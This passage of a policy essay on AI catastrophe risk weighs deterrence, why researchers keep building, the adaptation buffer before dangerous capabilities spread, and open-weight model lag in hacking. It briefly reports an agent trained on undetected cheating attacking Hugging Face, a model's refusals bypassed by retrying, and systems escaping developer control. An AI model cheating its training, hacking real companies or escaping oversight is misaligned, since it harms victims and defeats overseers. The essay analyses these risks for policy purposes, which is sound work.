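2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

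Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is easier than defence. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a saboteur can pass off damage as an ordinary fault. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and would push the cost of a large project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They conclude that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is already the default and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations.

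They nevertheless recommend that states cooperate to keep MAIM stable by making clear which acts would provoke which response, putting data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. They also recommend inspections, so that a rival does not attack a facility that only runs a consumer chatbot. The inspections, at least, are close to what MIRI wants. The direct channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on for reporting incidents would also help, since each side could use it to tell an accident from an attack. The main difference is that MIRI's agreement would define a violation in advance, whereas under MAIM each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

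That discretion is a serious weakness. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but companies improve AI a little at a time, and a bid for dominance may not look like one in any single training run. A state that attacks too early risks a war over an ordinary commercial model. If it waits for clearer evidence, it may attack too late, particularly if AI systems have begun to improve themselves quickly. Deterrence also works only on leaders who believe the threat is real and that their project would be detected.

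Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The threat of sabotage is supposed to restrain such leaders even if they don't believe the risk is high, which is an advantage over any plan that requires everyone to agree about the danger first.

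But they don't mean the standoff to last for decades. While it lasts, they expect states that want AI's benefits to accept more inspection, which would make it safer for everyone to proceed. They deal with terrorists separately, through controls on chips and model weights. Someone who favours adaptation could welcome this plan as a way to gain time, provided she is willing to accept the risk of war that comes with it.

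The threat also does little to restrain competition between companies in the same country. OpenAI and Anthropic are not going to attack each other's data centres, and China would have no obvious reason to intervene until one of them came close to building something that threatened it. The American government could restrain both companies with an ordinary law, for as long as it was willing to let its lead over China shrink.

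## How incentives and psychology separate stated risk from conduct

An AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent and keeps building AI can point to its benefits, or to rivals who would build it anyway. Either point might justify her choice, but neither is necessarily her reason for it. She may have joined for the salary and the interesting work, and come across the argument about rivals later. If so, the argument could still be sound, but refuting it would not make her resign.

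Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss how AI researchers justify their work in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that when parents ask researchers why they are doing this, some now reply that China would otherwise get there first, which is not what people said when OpenAI began. They guess that the reply is popular because it sounds like it could justify the work. The timing is weak evidence that something else keeps people building, since someone who started for a bad reason can later find a good one to continue.

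### Pay, and the thought that someone else will do it

The simplest explanation is money. A researcher who thinks OpenAI will probably destroy the world whether or not she works there would give up a six- or seven-figure salary by leaving, and save nobody. The philosopher Carissa Véliz suggests in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) that some executives overrate the protection of their fortunes and bunkers, and that, like bankers before 2008, they mostly put other people at risk. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* adds that fast progress could decide whether a person in charge today dies of old age, a private motive that overlaps with Nick Bostrom's argument for hurrying.

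Pay better explains why someone stays at an AI company than why she tells the public that her work might kill them. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that such warnings are poor marketing because they invite pauses in AI development and could hurt the companies' stock market debuts.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested what people will do for a small payment, and how much an excuse adds. They gave 124 people, mostly students, a choice between saving a healthy young mouse and receiving €10 to have it gassed. Everyone first watched a video of a gassing, and 46 per cent took the money. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died otherwise, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

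Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose to kill received €10, and one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. This time 58.6 per cent took the money. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone else in her group will refuse. If she also refuses, she gives up €10 for a 10 per cent chance of saving the mice, so refusing is worthwhile only if their deaths matter to her more than ten times as much as the money. As this reasoning predicts, people who thought their own choice was unlikely to affect the outcome were much more willing to kill.

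One willing person was enough to kill all the mice in a group, and a race to build superintelligence works in much the same way. Every mouse in every group died, but the excuse had little to do with that. Even if people in groups had been no more willing to kill than people deciding alone, more than 99 per cent of groups would have contained at least one person who took the money. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 9 per cent of participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone.

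This experiment put no lives at risk, so applying its result to AI is an inference. But Elon Musk has explained his own conduct in almost the same way. In 2025 he said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI until he realised it was happening whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

The excuse that one person's choice makes no difference is weaker when the possible harm is so large. If one engineer's resignation lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. To use the excuse, she has to believe her influence is far smaller than that. A junior engineer whom the company could replace within a week might reasonably believe this, but the founder of a leading company could not.

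Social norms may also limit the excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments on whether people justify selfish choices by saying "if I don't do it, someone else will". They conclude that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear moral norm reduces use of the excuse. In their 2017 working paper, they made the stronger claim that people do not use it at all where a norm condemns the act. AI research currently has no strong professional taboo against building systems that one considers deadly. If the cautious version of the finding is right, such a taboo might change more minds than further argument about China.

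### Convenient beliefs

Motivated reasoning means believing something because one would like it to be true. It should lead people whose careers depend on AI to think AI is safe, so it doesn't easily explain why some of them say it might kill everyone. It is more likely to affect the beliefs that let them keep working on AI, such as that their own company is unusually careful or that a pause would never hold. Field's survey found that researchers who want AGI soon tend to think we can always switch it off. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but those researchers could equally have judged the risk small and chosen a policy to match.

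The experimental evidence is mixed. The economists Danzer and Holzmann report that, in a preregistered experiment on consumption, excuses such as "if I don't, someone else will" changed people's beliefs about how common selfish behaviour is and how acceptable others find it. The excuses also made being selfish feel less wrong. People seem to adjust their beliefs to suit what they want to do.

Falk and colleagues found less evidence that people adjust their beliefs to excuse their choices. Their participants generally overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide whether the mice lived, whereas underestimating it would have made a selfish choice easier to excuse. In another version, people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer, and uninvolved spectators were asked to predict the results. The spectators, who had nothing to excuse, held much the same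 beliefs as the people deciding. Neither team studied AI developers, who have had years rather than minutes to form self-serving beliefs.

### How people judge human extinction

The gap between stated risk and priorities also appears among people who earn nothing from AI. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese about extinction from any cause. The median American put the chance this century at 5 per cent but said it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

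People's answers also depended heavily on whether they had to choose between priorities. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When a second sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a Harvard audience on whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The ranking results are a reason for caution about surveys like this, because people can agree with such a statement without deciding which other issues should get lower priority.

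Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first said how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. This comparison was meant to highlight how much worse extinction is, and it lowered the median probability people required for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Yet when they divided limited resources between extinction risk and ordinary problems, they favoured work on extinction risk about as much as the control group did (0.64 against 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3, a difference that could easily be chance).

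The second experiment had 568 participants, some of whom received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying an event's probability by its consequences. The trained participants' priorities did not change either, but their median estimate of the probability of extinction fell from 12 per cent to 5 per cent.

So people's priorities don't seem to follow from their estimates in any simple way. Participants may have had good reasons for this, such as believing that clinics reliably help people while nobody knows how to prevent extinction. Coleman and colleagues say they did not look closely at such beliefs, and they acknowledge that people's stated beliefs may not be their true ones.

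In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked British adults to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Of those who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, only 23 per cent thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from nothing to 80. A reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future raised this to 50 per cent, and a description of a wonderful future raised it to 77 per cent. Most people seem to think of the deaths before they think of the future generations that would be lost.

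This helps explain why voters don't treat extinction as a special category, but not why they would be indifferent to it, because a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of humanity would also be appalling. It also doesn't fit the people whose conduct is most puzzling. In a small sample of people devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 of 28 judged extinction uniquely bad without any prompting, so forgetting about the future doesn't explain why such people would work calmly at AI companies.

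### Yudkowsky and Soares on why people join the race

Yudkowsky and Soares think self-interest explains some of the AI race, but less than cynics suppose, and they put more weight on habit. Bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, whereas AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe. Whole professions can get used to needless danger without anyone being wicked. Anaesthetists once accepted between 1 and 10 deaths in every 10,000 cases for more than two decades, partly because surgery was even more dangerous. They then cut the rate about a hundredfold with simple monitoring.

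They also blame optimism. A contractor who has never built a bridge and gives a "20 per cent" chance of running into problems is probably trying to sound humble without alarming the client. On this view, even a high P(doom) may understate the risk.

People can also believe that AI will probably cause a catastrophe without feeling what that would mean. Some critics cite OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, who said that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there will be great companies". They think someone who pictured their friends and their friends' children dead would not talk like that. Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in 2006 that people who would never hurt a child discuss the end of humanity calmly.

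Their last suggestion is a selection effect, in which people who fully grasped the danger did not start AI companies, so the people in charge are those who found a way to be comfortable with it. I find this the most convincing part because it doesn't require guessing at anyone's hidden feelings. If a hundred able people disagree about whether a careful company could manage the risk, the optimists among them will found the companies, even if all hundred reasoned honestly.

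The rest of the argument relies on historical anecdotes and on the two men's acquaintance with many of the people concerned, and they say that much of it is guesswork. It also assumes that building superintelligence means nearly certain death. If a researcher puts the risk at 15 per cent and would accept 30 per cent for the benefits, her conduct needs no special explanation. The bridge comparison leaves out those benefits, but it is still apt if developers could make AI much safer by waiting, as engineers can make a bridge safer by adding steel.

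### Whether a stated probability can guide action

So far I have assumed that people who state a probability believe it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, lists other uses for predictions, including small talk, attention and reputation. A researcher who says "10 per cent" might mean only that she is worried and thinks others should be, or that she doesn't know. Geoffrey Hinton, when he gave his own 10 per cent, said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. If she means no more than that by her number, her conduct can hardly be inconsistent with it.

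In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also argue, on political grounds, that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts open-weight models has to justify the restriction to the people who lose by it, and a forecaster's guess gives it no reasons to offer them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so their argument doesn't excuse a researcher from acting on her own 15 per cent estimate of the risk.

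Two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, writing in Breakthrough Journal, want analysts to examine how each catastrophe would happen before attaching numbers to it. They criticise a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war, because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. They ask why an AI that commandeered so much industry could not also make more warheads. It's a good question, though one could answer it by taking the nuclear scenario more seriously. They also think the fixation on extinction distracts from misuse and from disasters that would kill hundreds of millions but not everyone.

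They are less persuasive about the Hugging Face attack, which they attribute to training that rewarded undetected cheating and to a poorly contained test with the usual safeguards switched off. That explanation may well be right, but knowing how an agent learned to break into computers doesn't make it less dangerous, and this one attacked a real company.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that an estimated probability of extinction needs its own evidence, because almost any sacrifice looks worthwhile once extinction enters the calculation. Its model is the work of Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others, who calculated in 1942 that an atomic explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. The demand for evidence is reasonable, but the example seems to support requiring it from developers, since the people who wanted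 to set off the bomb had to show beforehand that it would not kill everyone. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so developers who followed the same rule would have to wait for one.

The usual reply to all these critics is that governments have to decide anyway. A government that lets companies build without limit is treating the risk as acceptable, whether or not it states a figure. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* accepts percentages as long as everyone reads them as degrees of confidence, not lottery odds. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high.

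How precise a risk estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose someone thinks the risk is somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent. If her break-even risk is 2 per cent, like Scott Aaronson's, she already knows enough to oppose building. If it is 30 per cent, she doesn't know enough to decide, and the critics' complaint matters a great deal. For policies short of a halt, the range may matter less. A comment on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argues that risks of 2 and 17 per cent call for much the same response, an effort to make the risk far smaller.

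Forecasts of smaller disasters might eventually improve these estimates, because people can check whether those forecasts were right. Harford describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems predict losses caused by AI, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050.

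### Telling conviction from rationalisation

A bad motive does not refute an argument. If a researcher with valuable shares says that rivals will carry on when her company stops, whether she is right depends on the rivals, not on her shares. Likewise, Big Technology notes that warning of disaster can lead to book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but that this "doesn't invalidate the warnings".

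Motives matter when we have to take someone's word. Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, so an assurance that it is safe should count for less when it comes from someone whose wealth depends on its release. This conflict of interest is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

Everyday behaviour is a poor test of whether researchers believe their own risk estimates. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction, to use a half-joking example from the Irish Times, still has reason to invest in a pension, because there is a 90 per cent chance she will need the money. Living for the moment doesn't show indifference to the risk either. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which uses an economic model and not an experiment, finds that a risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in the future,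 even in preventing extinction.

People reveal more about their motives when their stated reason stops favouring what they want. Someone who builds AI only because others will should welcome an agreement that stops everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect her at least to raise the idea of a treaty. Dario Amodei's call for pacing partly meets that test. He opposes a halt, but this doesn't prove that he is rationalising, because he also claims that AI's benefits are great. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is weak evidence either way, since a company that sincerely believed the race argument might have made the same decision as one looking for an excuse.

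A resignation like Jacob Coxon's is better evidence of belief because it usually means giving up money, but staying isn't evidence of disbelief. Neel Nanda says he stays only because his work reduces the risk. He could make that claim testable by saying now what evidence would change his mind, so others could see whether he left if it appeared.

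## The time between a dangerous capability and its spread

Someone who rejects a halt because other people would keep building has to expect that dangerous capabilities will eventually reach people who want to misuse them. If she relies on adaptation, the defences must take less time to build than a capability takes to reach those people after somebody sees it coming.

### Why old capabilities become cheap

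The best AI model costs more to train every year because leading companies put more chips into each new one. But the cost of matching an existing model falls over time, as researchers find more efficient training methods and chipmakers sell more computation per dollar.

Bernardi and colleagues cite GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that took at least $4.6 million of computation to train. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. That is one company's claim about one model, but if the price had kept falling at the same rate, it would now be about $4,600. At that rate, a model that costs a billion dollars to train would cost a million six years later.

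A terrorist group would sooner download a model than train one, so its access depends more on how many organisations could publish such a model than on its own ability to build one. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. A single release is enough to spread a dangerous capability, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Suppose that each developer with such a capability independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it off the internet for a year. The chance that all of them do so is 59 per cent with five developers and 5 per cent with 29.

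Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A rule with a frontier target applies to whichever models are currently the most advanced, so it covers only a few companies with enormous data centres. A rule with a fixed-capability target applies to any model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. That ability stays dangerous however old the model is, and the rule has to cover more people every year as the ability gets cheaper.

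She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research into better algorithms for the same reason. Without such a ban, permanent non-proliferation becomes more intrusive and less effective the longer it lasts.

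### When the adaptation buffer opens and closes

Toner wants society to use the adaptation buffer rather than let dangerous models spread and hope for the best. The buffer opens when people can clearly forecast that AI will soon have a particular dangerous capability, and closes when that capability is widely available. In between, defenders know roughly what attackers will be able to do, and most attackers can't do it yet.

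Toner gives biological threats as an example of a buffer that has already begun. When OpenAI released its research tool Deep Research, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner thought this forecast was clear enough to start work on defences at once.

Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by giving people earlier warning of a dangerous capability. AI companies already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. If a model almost succeeds, the trial gives some warning about the next one. Limited delays in release also lengthen the buffer, because the capability spreads later. Toner supports the present arrangement, in which companies keep new frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years afterwards. She is happy for people to call that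 non-proliferation, and objects only to hoping it can be kept up for ever.

The start and end of the buffer are both imprecise. A forecast helps only if the people who would build the defences believe it. The buffer ends at the latest when an open-weight model with the capability is released, but it may end earlier for a skilled attacker. Bernardi and colleagues point out that users can often get round a closed model's safeguards, and that thieves or insiders could leak its weights. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

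### What defenders have to finish in that time

The buffer has to be long enough for all three steps of Bernardi and colleagues' adaptation cycle: assessing the risk, choosing a response, and implementing and evaluating it.

Assessing a risk requires working out how the capability would lead to harm, and the evidence for that arrives gradually. Registration of large training runs can provide hints of a new capability before it exists. Tests before release show what the finished model can do, and usage data and incident reports come later. The later evidence is usually better, but waiting for it leaves less time before the capability spreads.

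Choosing a response also takes time, especially if engineers have to invent it. Researchers then must find out whether it is worth the money and how much harmless activity it would obstruct.

Even when experts agree on a measure, people may still fail to put it in place. Governments took decades to act against smoking after they understood the harm. Officials and companies may not have heard of the measure, or may lack the staff and money to carry it out, and some measures need several countries to cooperate. In one better precedent, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks because they expected the spread of AI that could find software flaws.

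### A worked example

Suppose forecasters see a capability coming six months before any model has it, and open-weight models gain it four months after the first model does. The buffer is ten months. Suppose also that the defence takes 24 months, with three to assess the risk, five to choose a response and sixteen to install it. Defenders are then only two months into installing it when the capability becomes widely available, and society is exposed for the remaining 14 months. Each row below changes one of these assumptions.

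| Change to the example | Usable buffer | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 14 months |
| Forecasters see the capability 12 months ahead | 16 months | 8 months |
| Developers delay open releases by another 6 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| Nobody acts on the forecast until a model has the capability | 4 months | 20 months |
| The defence takes 12 months | 10 months | 2 months |

Forecasting a capability a month earlier gives defenders as much extra time as delaying its release by a month, but only if someone acts on the forecast. Speeding up the defence helps most here because the defence takes longest.

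If each month of exposure carries a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous attack, the chance over 14 months is about 13 per cent. But a defence usually gives some protection before it is finished. If protection builds up evenly over the sixteen months of installation, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, and it would fall further if defenders protected the most dangerous targets first. Relying on adaptation requires a large part of the defences, though not all of them, to be finished in time.

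### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the one part of this calculation that people measure regularly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates it from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate, also for hacking.

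| Published | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, two leading open-weight models of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
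| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, the leading open-weight model | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

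Attackers who wait for an open-weight model also pay less. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. V4-Pro refused only a few tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by trying again.

AISI concluded that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025. Epoch's October figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3, is at the top of AISI's range, so the gap may have stopped narrowing, or the two tests may just differ.

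Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months in general capability is probably too low. Its method counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The gap in scores suggests a similar lag. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap is about seven months of progress.

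Epoch adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and these don't appear in the index.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were some of the biggest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded as of April 2026. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched only the models from before those advances. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it was probably the open-weight model most capable of hacking at its release, but well behind the strongest closed American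 models. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the April advances.

These disagreements matter less than they might seem to, because with any lag in the table, a defence that takes two years has to begin well before a model has the capability. In the worked example, society is exposed for 15 months with the shortest lag, three months, and for eight months with the longest, ten months. AISI reasonably describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, but it is only the second half of Toner's buffer.

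Defenders have better tools than most attackers during the lag, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to share them. Some people argue that this solves the problem, since a newer model can always defend against an older one. Toner thinks it will help in some cases, but it depends on somebody installing the newer tools. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) observes that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week.

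### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", expect it to change the economy slowly because companies have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation before a new capability matters much. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first, so Kapoor and Narayanan don't play down misuse on the same grounds, though critics sometimes assume they do. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they base their view of misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how much resilience society can build.

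They wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation of what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it meets three criteria:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect and not harm that has happened.
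- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on the company and its honest users as well as on terrorists.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through emergency powers or executive orders.

The more of these criteria an intervention meets, the stronger the justification it needs. Voluntary tests before a model's release hardly count as extraordinary, but requiring a licence for every open-weight model would. MIRI's proposed halt would be precautionary and restrict thousands of harmless researchers, but it need not bypass normal government, since legislatures could debate and ratify the treaty.

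Kapoor and Narayanan expect non-proliferation to require increasingly harsh restrictions. If open-weight models are only months behind, a government that is serious about keeping a capability scarce has to restrict those models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The next powerful technology would require the same restrictions. The policy is also brittle, because one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it, and a country that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more. Better defences for hospitals and power grids help against any attacker, whatever tools they use.

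Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of computer security. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders made them standard equipment, and had better access to the systems they were testing than attackers did. The American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, but courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

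These precedents are good for hacking but weaker for biology. Encryption mostly protects people, so we can learn little from its spread about what would happen if a mostly destructive capability spread. A software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do that with immune systems. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on the practical steps between knowing how to make a pathogen and making one, such as buying materials and acquiring laboratory skill, at which governments can intervene without restricting AI.

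Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have done so little to build resilience because so many people have to act. A legislature has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of hospitals and local authorities have to follow advice. In the United States, procedures and veto powers that have built up over decades make this very hard. A restriction on AI companies, by contrast, may need only a decision by the president. It is also morally satisfying, since it puts the burden on the companies that create the risk.

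The explanation is convincing, but it also counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal. A government that is bad at ordinary policymaking will be slow to put each defence in place, and in the worked example slow defence is the main reason society is exposed. They reply that governments should get better at policymaking, both for AI and for every future technology. They may be right, but that improvement could take longer than the buffer allows.

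### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's case for non-proliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders can keep up. An engineered virus spreads by itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many natural viruses still have no cure. Power and water systems often run software that goes unpatched for years or decades, because operators can't switch it off or because the firm that wrote it has closed. Defenders have to find every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. They conclude that a technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and can do catastrophic harm.

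They name frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, as an exception that is easier to defend. A result from October 2026 suggests that the exception is narrower than they thought. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before all users have received it, and the code shows where the flaw is. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

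Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of security to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are. Sellers would need a licence that covers each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check that the chips stayed in place, and the chips could report their location or stop working if someone moved them. Information security means protecting model weights, though only against terrorists and disloyal employees, because Hendrycks and colleagues consider protection against a superpower implausible. AI security covers safeguards in the models, with identity checks so that a virologist could still get help that the model would refuse an anonymous user.

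Kapoor and Narayanan object that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, while Hendrycks and colleagues think chips are one. Chips limit who can build the next frontier model much more than who can reproduce or run an old one. Toner similarly says that export controls can reduce the number of countries and companies able to build the largest data centres, but can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. Chip tracking therefore seems promising for enforcing an agreement between the United States and China, but poorly suited to stopping a terrorist group five years after a capability first appears.

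Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as good at virology as an expert. This is easier to defend than chip tracking, at least for a while, because only developers who can build such a model need to cooperate. Several of them are Chinese, including the makers of both open-weight models that AISI tested. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would agree because neither country gains if terrorists get hold of such a model, the same reason the United States once helped Russia secure its uranium. The Next Web reported in August that even the White House's own voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models did not cover open ones.

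The two sides may disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Toner finds that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, want open releases delayed by a year or two and better protection against theft, so that defenders have time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help in the short run. In the worked example, an extra delay of 14 months would remove the exposure, provided that defenders used the time. The two sides mainly disagree about what should happen if the defences are still not ready when the delay ends. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the ban, while Toner expects it would stop working.

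Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that attackers have the advantage, and their critics may be right that restrictions on access weaken over time. If both are right, neither resilience nor non-proliferation would be enough for that capability, and the remaining choice would be whether to create it at all. Developers could try to leave it out of their models, though a model that knows no virology is less useful to people developing vaccines. Someone whose high estimate comes mainly from engineered pandemics, and who thinks attackers have a lasting advantage, has much less reason to prefer adaptation to a halt than someone mainly worried about hacking.

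### What the adaptation buffer cannot cover

Toner claims only that her strategy is a better bet against misuse than permanent restrictions, not that it will work. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption and international crises. A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, in which case there would be no lag before the capability spread.

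Faster progress shortens the buffer without making the defences quicker to build. If all AI developers moved twice as fast, the six months of warning in the worked example would shrink to three and the four-month lag to two, leaving a buffer of five months and society exposed for 19. (If only the closed companies sped up, open-weight models might fall further behind, which would help.) AI could speed up some defensive work, such as finding flaws in software, but it will do less for a hospital that has to find the money to replace its computers. This is a practical concern because METR found that AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress.

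Toner's argument also does not cover AI takeover. She points out that people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against takeover. The worked example suggests another reason for doubt. Misuse by terrorists becomes likely when a capability spreads, so defenders can use the months between the first model and its open equivalents to prepare. A system that escapes its developer's control is dangerous as soon as it is built, even if nobody else has anything like it. In that case the lag adds nothing to the buffer, and defenders have only the six months of warning.

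## Defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered pathogens

A strategy that relies on the adaptation buffer needs a plan for which defences to build during it. The most developed plans cover hacking and engineered pathogens. Both kinds of attack require several steps, and a defence can stop the attacker at any of them. Cyber defence is further along, partly because engineers can test a fix on a computer within hours. Defences against an epidemic have to work on people and in buildings, and nobody can fully test them beforehand.

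### What AI can do in a cyberattack

An attack on an organisation's network usually goes through five steps:

1. The attacker finds a weakness, such as a software flaw or an employee who will give away a password.
2. He uses it to get into one machine.
3. He moves from machine to machine until he controls an administrator's account.
4. He steals the organisation's data, or locks or destroys it.
5. People who depend on the organisation suffer, for example because a hospital cancels their operations.

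Repairing flaws removes many of the openings in the first two steps. Strong login checks and keeping sensitive machines off the internet make the second and third steps harder. Security staff who watch the network may catch the intruder during the third. Backups limit the harm in the last two. All of these defences also work against an AI agent that breaks in without anyone's instruction.

AISI tests how much of a simulated cyberattack a model can complete alone. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish two of these simulations. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company in six of ten attempts, and a shorter attack on an industrial control system in three of ten.

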